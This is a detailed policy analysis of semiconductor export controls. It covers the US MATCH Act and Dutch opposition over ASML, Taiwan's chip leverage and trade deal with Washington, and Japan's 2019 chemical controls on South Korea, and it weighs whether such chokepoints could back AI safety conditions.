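The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would set allies a deadline to copy American controls on chipmaking equipment and require the US government to impose its own controls if they missed it. Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim as the lead Senate sponsors and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer as a cosponsor.

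The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) asks allies for two kinds of control. The first is a ban on exporting "covered" equipment to anywhere in China, or servicing it there. Covered equipment consists of tools and components that China and the other countries of concern do not make in large numbers to the market leader's standard. It includes every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay", which would end the distinctions that the American and Dutch governments had drawn between these machines since 2023. It also includes some etching and deposition tools, which matter more to American and Japanese companies than to ASML.

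There is an exception for existing foreign-owned factories in China. It would protect the memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix already run there, but not new ones.

The second control would apply to particular factories and to a wider range of goods. The bill's opening findings name 15 Chinese companies. Five are Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The other ten, including the lithography company SMEE, mostly make equipment. The binding provisions cover any facility that one of the first five has ever owned or controlled, even if it makes only old types of chip. They also cover Chinese equipment makers and companies with joint ventures or research agreements with any of these firms. Allies would have to refuse licences for exports to these facilities and for servicing there. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and advice given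 remotely.

Allies would have 150 days from the bill's enactment to comply. The Commerce and State Departments would then have to certify to Congress that every supplier country had complied, or list those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking verifiable steps. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the Dutch government would have until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension.

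For any country on the list, the US government would have to impose the controls itself. The bill provides a broader basis for this than the existing FDPR. A foreign machine could come under US rules if it was the product of American technology, contained any amount of controlled American content, or contained a chip presumably designed or made with American tools, as almost every modern machine does. The agencies could also control machines indirectly by limiting what foreign companies do with essential American components. For instance, they could allow Cymer to send light sources to Veldhoven only for machines that ASML did not sell to China, and Dutch officials would have no part in enforcing this.

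The United States could lift its own controls for an ally that later adopted matching ones. If the ally then weakened its policy, the United States would have to reimpose the controls within 60 days of finding the change. The act would expire after five years.

For the House Foreign Affairs Committee's meeting on 22 April, Baumgartner offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It would give allies 240 days, with a possible extension of 60 more. It would also replace the policy of refusing every licence for the listed factories with a presumption of refusal, which leaves some room for exceptions. Its other terms are no more lenient toward allies. It mentions removing their existing exemptions as one way to impose the controls, which could end the Dutch exemption of December 2024. It would also have the Commerce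 Department write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain the penalties for disobeying.

The revised text of the MATCH Act forbids the Commerce Secretary to extend the deadline in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The bill is partly a response to American toolmakers, who have complained for years that US rules block them from sales their foreign competitors can still make. In 2022 the Biden administration restricted American companies first, in order to win over the Dutch. The bill's supporters want the restrictions to apply to American and allied companies at the same time.

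The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to American Compass, a conservative group that has campaigned for it. American Compass also reports that senators put a stronger version into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. This would improve its chances of becoming law, because Congress passes a defence bill every year and members are reluctant to vote against one.

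### The Dutch campaign in 2026

NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that Dutch ministers went to Washington over the bill in June, the second visit by cabinet members in a short time. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, met his American counterpart and seemed mainly irritated.

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica the same month. The United States had launched the group in December 2025 to coordinate the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, while the Netherlands attended the opening meeting without signing. Membership gives the Dutch government a place in discussions of supply security, but no say over what Congress passes. The MATCH Act was still before Congress in the autumn, after the Netherlands had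 joined.

By then, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) had estimated that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales. ASML sold €11.7 billion in goods and services in the third quarter of 2026. If China accounts for a fifth of sales, ASML would sell a little over €9 billion a year there at that pace, so the estimate implies the loss of most of its Chinese business. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but China's state-backed effort to make immersion machines gives his argument some support.

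The Dutch government objected mainly to the United States deciding what ASML may export. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the foreign ministry in November called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Stanciuc also reports that support for the bill grew in Washington after reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would not be dictated to. Quell adds that the cabinet was also preparing for the bill to pass.

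On 30 November Sjoerdsma took the matter to a meeting of EU trade ministers in Brussels. He said afterwards that large member states supported him and that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, also wanted the bill dropped. He raised it with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, but Greer does not control Congress. According to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026), the ministers had already discussed how the EU might respond if the bill became law. Sjoerdsma would not say which measures they had considered, but he said a joint European response was very important. The Anti-Coercion Instrument is an obvious option, but using it would be slow.

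On 3 December the lower house of the Dutch parliament announced a letter to Congress, an unusual step reported in Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). The next day Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet would write as well. He called the bill exceptionally unwise, and unnecessary given the rules and agreements already in force, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

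Support for tighter controls was growing in Washington. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China and wanted them included in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support is important because his committee oversees export controls in the Senate.

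The MATCH Act might still be left out of the defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the act was too broad and needed changes. He said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not make them in time. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, because bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Gallego still expected enough support to continue restricting China's access to chip technology. Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington for two more days of talks. It is unclear whether the Dutch campaign had influenced Gallego.

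### Resisting without making demands

The main effect of Dutch resistance has been delay. It may have spared ASML some restrictions for a year or two, and the company made a great deal of money in China during that time. Delay was a realistic aim because the Netherlands only had to keep things as they were, while Washington had to act to change them. With an AI safety condition, the Dutch government would instead have to act first, and delay would help the American developers.

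If the Dutch government threatened to withhold EUV machines from the suppliers of American AI companies, it would put ASML's best customers at risk, and ASML would probably also argue against it, in The Hague and in Washington. In the dispute over China, by contrast, the company and the government have wanted roughly the same thing, and ASML's engineers and lobbyists have helped to make the Dutch case.

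Former US officials said they held back from using the FDPR because they valued the Netherlands as an ally that was slowly coming round. That reason for keeping their strongest measures in reserve might disappear too if the Dutch cut off chipmaking machines to change American AI policy. The Dutch would also need to consider China, which has its own ways of pressuring them, as it showed in the 2025 dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia.

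The Dutch came closest to changing American conduct in October 2022, when the United States restricted the etching and deposition tools they had complained about. American companies lost sales, but Washington was willing to impose the restrictions because it wanted them for its own reasons. A Dutch request on AI safety would have its best chance where part of the US government already wanted the rule and could use an ally's insistence to get it adopted.

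## Taiwan's use of its chip industry for security and trade

Taiwan has a more direct hold on American AI companies than the Netherlands does. TSMC makes AI chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, and North American customers provide about three-quarters of its revenue. But Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and hopes for its help if China attacks. Taiwan's leaders have mostly presented the chip industry as a reason for other countries to protect the island. They have openly moved to withhold chips only once, from South Africa in 2025, and suspended the plan after two days.

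### The silicon shield

The silicon shield is the claim that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan from attack. The phrase seems to come from Craig Addison, a writer in Hong Kong who had edited an electronics trade magazine. While Washington was debating a missile shield for East Asia, Addison (2000) argued in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* that Taiwan already had a silicon one that grew stronger each year. He expanded the argument into a book in 2001.

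Hsieh (2019) describes two ways Taiwan's chip industry might protect it. In the first, chips deter China because a war would damage an industry that China's economy needs. In the second, the United States and its allies would have to intervene because they could not do without the supply. However, the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for American sales of defensive weapons to Taiwan but does not promise that American forces will fight.

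Addison (2001) considered notebook computers as well as chips, pointing out that Japanese makers of notebooks and memory chips had outsourced much of their manufacturing to Taiwan. Over the following decade, Taiwanese companies moved nearly all their notebook assembly to mainland China, where labour was cheaper. Advanced chipmaking is much harder to move, but the relocation of notebook assembly shows that the world's dependence on Taiwan can shrink without a war.

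### Objections to the shield

China's leaders may want unification more than they want chips. An invasion would already expose China to sanctions, a collapse in foreign trade and possibly a war with the United States, and a government willing to accept those risks would probably not be deterred by a chip shortage. Defenders of the "silicon shield" can reply that a shortage only has to add to the losses China expects, which might deter an invasion if the decision were close.

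That reply is reasonable, but American export controls are reducing how much the shield adds. After new US rules took effect on 19 November 2026, TSMC decided to halt some Chinese orders for chips of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers will mostly have to use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which make chips similar to those Chinese foundries can already produce. Because China can buy less from TSMC, it would lose less by attacking Taiwan. The American stake in Taiwan has not shrunk in the same way, so the second version of the shield now matters more than the first.

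The factories might also tempt China to seize them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Bloomberg also reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this. Neither company confirmed the report.

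Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, two American scholars, went further in 2021 and proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Destroying or disabling the factories would prevent China from capturing them in working order, which might help deter an invasion. It would also remove one of America's reasons to keep fighting, since winning the war would not restore the chip supply for years.

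Remote disabling would also matter for Dutch leverage because it would stop production almost at once, unlike a refusal to sell new machines. But the Dutch government would need ASML's cooperation, and it would be shutting down factories in Taiwan to influence companies in California. A Dutch cabinet seems very unlikely to do this in peacetime.

The best-supported objection is that depending on Taiwan's chips gives other countries a reason to move production elsewhere. The United States has been pressing TSMC to build factories in the US since 2020.

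### The controls on South Africa

South Africa broke off formal relations with Taiwan in the 1990s, but Taiwan kept a representative office in Pretoria that worked much like an embassy. In April 2024 the South African government gave formal notice that the office must move to Johannesburg, away from the seat of government, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese Pressure Shreds Taiwan’s Ties With South Africa* (2025).

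Taiwan's economics ministry responded on 23 September 2025 by announcing export controls on 47 products. Li and Gorin's *Taipei Restricts Chip Exports to South Africa as Diplomatic Row Deepens* reports that these included computer chips and memory, and O'Kane's *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls* (2025) also mentions diodes. Exporters would need advance approval to sell most chips to South Africa. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called this the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China.

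The ministry had allowed 60 days for consultation before the controls would take effect, although several headlines gave the impression that they were already in force. Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists them as a proposal with no implementation date. South Africa's foreign ministry replied publicly that the country was a critical supplier of platinum-group metals such as palladium, which chipmakers need. This looks like a hint that South Africa had leverage of its own. On 25 September Taiwan suspended the plan. Its foreign ministry linked the decision to a South African request for negotiations, according to BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025), which also took the reversal as a sign that Taiwan was uncomfortable with using chips this way.

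Taiwan could fairly claim that the threat worked, since it wanted talks and apparently got them within two days, though it is less clear that the chips were the reason. Officials and industry groups warned of damage to South African electronics, telecoms and car parts, but experts thought the risk to the country was low, according to TechCentral's *South Africa faces Taiwan chip export curbs* (2025). South Africa may have wanted to end an embarrassing dispute more than it feared a shortage. It also did not drop its demand, and in early October Bloomberg was still describing a campaign to downgrade the relationship.

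Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said in November 2025 that the government was assessing chip export controls among other measures, though he hoped not to need them, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). The columnist Karishma Vaswani urged the government to be bolder, arguing in *Taiwan Should Play Its Chips Card More Often* (2025) that Taiwan had only a brief chance to turn its technological lead into diplomatic influence.

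South Africa was about as easy a target as Taiwan could have chosen. It is a small customer, Taiwan does not rely on it for defence, and the dispute concerned Taiwan's own international standing, which Taiwanese voters care about far more than American AI policy. Since Taiwan's government paused after two days even under those conditions, it is unlikely to begin a long confrontation with Washington.

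### The bargain with Washington

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said in a television interview in September 2025 that he had proposed a "50-50" split, in which American factories would make half of the chips Americans use. He argued that this would make Taiwan safer, because the United States could hardly defend the island while depending on it for nearly all its chips. Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and chief negotiator, said a few days later that Taiwan had not agreed to such a split and would not.

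The United States and Taiwan reached a deal on 15 January 2026 that did not include the number. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan would provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. The United States would cap its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent.

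The deal also rewards chipmakers for building in America by exempting them from some future duties under Section 232, a US law that allows import tariffs for national security reasons. While a company is building an American factory, it may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying these duties. Once the factory is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. For a factory designed to process 20,000 wafers a month, the company could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. If it used its full allowance, it would supply 50,000 a month in both periods, but 40 percent would come from the American factory once it was running at capacity.

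Lutnick also cited 40 percent when he promoted the deal, saying he wanted to bring that share of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng called this impossible. President Trump returned to the higher figure in July 2026, saying TSMC's expansion would help raise the American share of the chip market to 50 percent by the end of his term, according to TechNews 科技新報's *川普：台灣將倍增亞利桑那州晶圓廠規模，助美提高晶片市占率* (2026). The United States made less than 10 percent of the world's wafers in 2024.

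A fuller trade agreement followed on 12 February. The two governments have no formal relations, so their representative offices, AIT and TECRO, signed it. The agreement confirmed the 15 percent rate and exempted 2,072 products, nearly a fifth of Taiwan's exports to the United States, from additional tariffs (Taipei Times, 2026). Taiwan also agreed to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil by 2029, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

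AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* would leave Taiwan less free to set its own chip export policy. Taiwan promises to align its export controls with American ones, "particularly with respect to" the foreign direct product rule, and to enforce them with criminal penalties. It also resolves to spend more than 3 percent of its GDP on defence. In return, the agreement's security section offers smoother arms sales and says the United States will consider Taiwan's cooperation when granting tariff exceptions, but it contains no American promise to defend the island.

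Another clause could obstruct an AI safety condition. It bars Taiwan from requiring American companies to provide access to source code or other proprietary knowledge to do business there, although a regulator may still demand source code for a specific investigation. If Taiwan let Nvidia collect its chips only after Nvidia's customers had opened their models to inspectors, Washington could argue that this broke the agreement. A limit on computation might be easier to defend, because inspectors could check it without seeing the model.

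By late 2026, Taiwan had begun preparing to carry out its side of the agreement. In June, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were still not a crime in Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that by November the economics ministry was planning to align local rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR).

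The American side of the deal was less settled. After the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, the administration turned to Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices, to replace them, according to 應's *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心* (2026). In July it announced a 10 percent duty on some Taiwanese goods, as Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) reports. In November a US inquiry into excess industrial capacity recommended the agreed 15 percent tariff for Taiwan, without adding it to existing duties. Cheng expected the final rate in early 2027, according to 郭's *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加* (2026).

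Taiwan kept to the terms of the deal, although the ruling might have given it a reason to reopen them. Presumably this was because Washington could threaten it with other tariffs and because Taiwan wanted more from the United States than market access.

### Arizona and the newest processes

In 2020 TSMC planned to spend $12 billion in Arizona, and by March 2025 its planned American investment had reached $165 billion. In July 2026 it added $100 billion, an increase that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributed to the January deal. The $265 billion total would pay for 12 chip and packaging plants.

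Some reports now put TSMC's US investment at $365 billion instead of $265 billion. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026, its chairman, C. C. Wei, joked that every meeting with Trump cost him another $100 billion. Trump then told the audience that the total was $365 billion, and corrected Lutnick when he used the lower number. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported the increase as real. TSMC said afterwards that its total was still $265 billion and that it had added nothing since July (黃, *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*, 2026).

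Taiwan's government supports the expansion but wants to keep the best of the industry at home. After the July announcement, it repeated that TSMC's largest capacity and most advanced technology would remain in Taiwan, according to フォーカス台湾's *TSMCが米国に追加投資 政府「最大の生産能力や最先端技術は台湾に」* (2026). 三立新聞網's *台積法說／加碼千億後美國總共幾座廠？* reports that TSMC plans 13 advanced factories in Taiwan over the next few years. The company added four to its Arizona plans in July.

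The government can enforce this preference because large investments abroad need its approval, and a 2025 amendment to Taiwan's industrial innovation law lets it refuse them on national security grounds. Officials first described an "N-1" rule, under which factories abroad had to stay at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. In late 2025 they described a stricter "N-2" rule, which requires a two-generation gap.

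The rule's strictness depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC began 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2027. The gap is two generations if officials count A16, a refinement of the 2-nanometre process, as a separate generation, and one otherwise. TSMC also intends to bring A14, the process after A16, to Arizona, according to 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026). It plans to start A14 production in Taiwan in 2028, so a strict N-2 rule would probably keep A14 out of Arizona until well into the 2030s.

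The rule preserves less leverage over AI developers than it might appear to, because phone makers usually adopt TSMC's newest processes first. The Arizona site already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips on a 4-nanometre process, which even a strict N-2 rule allows. Losing Taiwan's production volume would hurt American AI companies more than losing its newest process. Arizona has also depended on Taiwan for packaging, as its first Blackwell wafers had to go there to be joined to their memory. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona that would end this dependence.

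### Withholding chips from an ally that Taiwan needs

If Taiwan's government ordered TSMC to stop making chips for American AI developers until they accepted outside testing, the developers would have nowhere else to get most of them. By the substitution test, Taiwan is probably stronger than any other chokepoint holder. But Taiwan would also lose heavily, because TSMC could not easily replace its American customers and Washington could block sales of the same chips elsewhere. The United States could also respond outside trade. It could delay weapons deliveries, or a president could say that he was no longer sure Taiwan was worth defending. Beijing would take note of such a statement, and a later American apology might not undo the damage to deterrence.

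A cutoff would also undermine the second version of the silicon shield. Americans have an interest in defending Taiwan partly because they expect it to keep supplying chips unless China interferes. If Taiwan stopped the supply itself, American politicians would have less reason to defend it and a stronger argument for moving the industry elsewhere.

Each new plant in Arizona makes the United States less vulnerable to a cutoff of Taiwanese chips. American officials want them mainly as insurance against a Chinese blockade or invasion, but the plants would be just as useful if the Taiwanese government stopped exports. The change will be slow. Wei said in 2025 that about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below would eventually be in Arizona. TSMC has since added four more factories there, so the share could be higher, depending on how fast the company builds in Taiwan. Even then,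 the United States would depend on Taiwan for much of its supply, and the Arizona plants would still rely on TSMC's engineers and research there.

Taiwan could preserve more of its leverage by refusing to let TSMC expand abroad, but it would face higher tariffs and anger in Washington. It has chosen to give up some leverage gradually in return for better trade terms and, it hopes, goodwill. Vaswani's argument that the chance is fleeting also applies to Taiwan, which could probably press American customers harder in 2027 than in 2035. It is unlikely to try while it needs American protection.

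Taiwan could more realistically help enforce conditions that Washington had already accepted. At American request, Taiwan is preparing export controls to keep AI chips from reaching China. Enforcing them requires records of who buys the chips and where they go. With some changes, those records could also help inspectors estimate how much computing power each American developer has.

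## Japan's 2019 controls on chip materials and South Korea's response

Taiwan suspended its planned controls on South Africa after two days, but Japan kept controls on South Korea, a far bigger customer and a fellow American ally, from July 2019 until 2023. For several months Japan held up chemicals that Samsung and SK Hynix used to make chips, though it never announced a ban or made an explicit demand. The dispute is unusually good evidence of how a chipmaking country responds to a threat from a supplier, because trade statistics record what South Korea bought, and from whom, before and after the controls began.

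### Licences for three materials

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during Japan's colonial rule. Japan's government held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. On 1 July 2019, with the quarrel unresolved, the Japanese trade ministry (METI) announced tighter controls on three materials:

- Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. The controls covered only the type for EUV machines, which Samsung was just starting to use.
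- Hydrogen fluoride, which etches away unwanted material and cleans wafers.
- Fluorinated polyimide, a tough plastic film for flexible screens, which matters more to display makers than to chipmakers.

Japanese exporters had used bulk licences covering repeated shipments. From 4 July they needed a separate licence for each contract, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) noted that they had to apply to METI's head office instead of a regional one. In August Japan also decided to remove South Korea from its "white list" of trusted buyers, which threatened to delay many other goods. Haggard and Kim, in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, count 707 products that these wider controls could cover and for which Japan supplied more than half of South Korea's imports. Japan never used the wider controls to stop shipments.

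The Japanese government said it had imposed the controls to protect national security. But when its chief spokesman, Yoshihide Suga, denied that they were retaliation, he also complained that Seoul had offered no satisfactory solution for the former wartime workers, according to The Japan Times' *Japan defends tighter export controls amid South Korea wartime labor row* (2019). The Korean government took this as confirmation that the controls were connected to the labor dispute.

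By restricting exports of chip-grade hydrogen fluoride, Japan could threaten a very large South Korean trade while risking only a small one of its own. In 2018, South Korea bought $67 million of the chemical from Japan and exported more than $120 billion of chips.

### South Korea's reply

South Korea took Japan off its own list of trusted trading partners and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in September. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer, cars and clothes, as well as holidays in Japan, and sales at the clothing chain Uniqlo fell by about 40 percent.

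South Korea also announced in August that it would leave an agreement under which the two countries shared military intelligence, mainly about North Korea. This horizontal escalation, from trade into security, alarmed the United States, which pressed South Korea to stay. On 22 November, hours before the agreement would have lapsed, South Korea suspended its withdrawal and the WTO case. Talks on export controls resumed in December, and Japan eased the photoresist rules the same month. The threat to leave the agreement probably helped to restart the talks, though South Korea also gave way under American pressure. South Korea revived the WTO case in 2020, but the two governments settled before there was a ruling.

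South Korea's most lasting response was to fund domestic suppliers. Haggard and Kim report that the government raised its budget for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won (about $1.8 billion) in 2020. It also offered 2.5 trillion won in loans for investment in foreign companies with useful technology.

### Supplies during the dispute

Japan approved its first photoresist shipment in August 2019 and resumed polyimide licences in September, but it did not approve any liquid hydrogen fluoride exports until mid-November. Korean production apparently never stopped. A Korean trade association's review a year later, reported by The Korea Times (2020), found that companies had avoided setbacks by finding other suppliers and making more of the materials in Korea.

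In September 2019 a Korean research institute surveyed 1,051 manufacturers, and 78 percent expected no effect on their business. Chipmakers were more worried, with 60 percent of those polled expecting disruption at their subcontractors. Haggard and Kim nevertheless found no statistically significant change in the chip industry's profitability between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. In Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, the trade economist Jeong In-gyo estimates that companies replacing Japanese supplies paid 110 or 120 won for what they could have bought for 100.

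Japanese suppliers suffered too. Stella Chemifa, a leading producer of hydrogen fluoride, saw its operating profit fall by 88 percent in a single quarter, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*

### Which dependence fell

The table shows Japan's shares of world supply, from the Heritage Foundation (2019), and of Korean imports, from the trade association figures in Asia Economy.

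| Material | World supply, 2019 | Korean imports, 2019 | Korean imports, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 92% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 70% | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The polyimide figures are the least reliable because the customs category includes many plastics that Japan's export controls did not cover. Japan still supplied over 90 percent of South Korea's polyimide imports in 2020 under a narrower definition.

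*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) estimates that Japan's controls cut the value of its hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 88 percent, and finds no fall for the other two materials. The paper compares Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of the same materials elsewhere and of other goods to South Korea. This helps separate the effect of the controls from general changes in demand, including those caused by the pandemic.

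South Korea's imports of chip-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan had not recovered by 2022. They fell from $66.9 million in 2018 to $9.4 million in 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. They rose to $12.5 million in 2021, then fell to $8.3 million in 2022.

The Korean company Soulbrain replaced much of the Japanese supply. In 2019 it was already selling hydrogen fluoride to Samsung and SK Hynix, and was building a plant to make it as pure as Japan's. South Korea also shifted some of its dependence to China, whose share of Korean hydrogen fluoride imports rose from 52 percent in 2018 to 78 percent in the first seven months of 2022, according to Li, who cites Korean government data.

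South Korea made much less progress with photoresist. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell, but spending on Japanese photoresist passed its 2018 level in 2020 and reached $367 million in 2021, because Korean chipmakers were buying more photoresist in total. Japan's share has kept falling since, to 65.4 percent in 2024, according to the trade site SemiMedia (2025).

Even that figure overstates South Korea's independence. Makioka and Zhang found that supplies of the less affected materials from Belgium rose more than fivefold, and note that Samsung was buying photoresist from a Belgian joint venture of Japan's JSR. Japanese companies also increased production inside South Korea. Neither source appears as Japanese in customs statistics, although both rely on Japanese expertise. JSR later bought Inpria, an American EUV photoresist company in which Samsung and SK Hynix had invested.

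The difference between the two materials largely reflects what Korean companies already knew how to make. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) studied Korean listed companies capable of producing the controlled materials. It found that after the controls these companies invested in production capacity and their sales rose, but they did not increase their research spending. It also found no evidence that government subsidies stimulated research, although subsidised companies became more profitable. Photoresist needed new knowledge as well as new plants, and Dongjin Semichem, a Korean chemical company, reached mass production only in late 2022, about three and a half years after the controls began.

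A supplier is therefore likely to lose part of its market even if it only delays shipments. It will lose the most where the customer already has a domestic producer that can expand. South Korea also had a strong incentive to replace Japanese photoresist, but five years later it still bought most of its imported photoresist from Japan.

### The settlement of 2023

On 6 March 2023 the South Korean government announced that a Korean foundation would use donations to compensate the victims of forced labour, so the Japanese companies would not have to pay. Seoul suspended the WTO case the same day. On 16 March Japan restored bulk licensing for the three materials, according to METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), which also records that South Korea would withdraw the complaint. Japan put South Korea back on its white list in July.

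Japan appears to have got roughly what it wanted, but the controls probably contributed little. The concession took nearly four years, and by then South Korea had replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride. President Moon Jae-in, who was in office when the controls began, never made the concession. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, took office in May 2022 wanting closer relations with Japan, and might well have made it without the controls.

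Japan had also made it hard to bargain by denying that the controls were connected to the labour dispute. The day after Seoul's announcement, the trade minister still called the two "completely unrelated", according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). The denial helped Japan defend itself at the WTO, where it could claim to be acting for national security, but it also meant Japan could not openly promise to lift the controls in return for a settlement. A government that wanted to attach AI safety conditions to chip supplies would have to state them, so it would lose this legal cover.

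### Japanese materials and tools in 2026

Japan still controls about 95 percent of the photoresist supply for EUV machines, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). In 2024 a state-backed investment fund bought the photoresist maker JSR, which should make it easier for the government to influence the company. Japan could also apply pressure faster by withholding photoresist than the Netherlands could by withholding ASML's machines, because factories use photoresist continuously and cannot store it for long.

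South Korea's memory industry would be among the first to suffer from a general cutoff of Japanese materials. SK Hynix buys most of its photoresist from Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and relies on JSR and Asahi Kasei for the material that encases its HBM stacks, according to TrendForce (2025). Japanese companies may supply as much as 70 percent of the world's silicon wafers. If South Korea tried to withhold HBM from American companies, the United States could ask Japan to withhold materials from South Korea. Japan might refuse, but South Korean ministers would have to consider that it might agree.

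In July 2023 Japan also began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including some for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning, unless the equipment was going to one of 42 friendly countries and territories. China was the main target, though the rule did not name it. Park (2026) writes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States persuaded Japan to act, and that some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo feared Chinese retaliation and lost sales. The decision helped Japan keep control of its own licensing through an exemption from American equipment rules. The MATCH Act now threatens that exemption.

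### Korean memory and the factories in China

South Korea's main asset, its memory chip industry, has become more valuable because memory is scarce. Two Korean companies, evidently Samsung and SK Hynix, make more than 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the type of memory stacked in HBM, and 51 percent of its NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. These figures come from a US trade finding described in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026).

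Micron, like Soulbrain in 2019, mainly needs more capacity, but a memory factory takes much longer to build than a chemical plant. Micron has made most of its advanced DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. If South Korea stopped supplying HBM, the United States would depend even more on those two countries for several years. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana but does not plan to start mass production there until the second half of 2029.

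American rules already limit what the Korean companies can sell. Since December 2024, the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) has covered Korean HBM sold to China. The November 2026 rule on remote access also narrowed a fast track that had let approved packaging companies handle advanced chips for designers in third countries. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports concern that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies.

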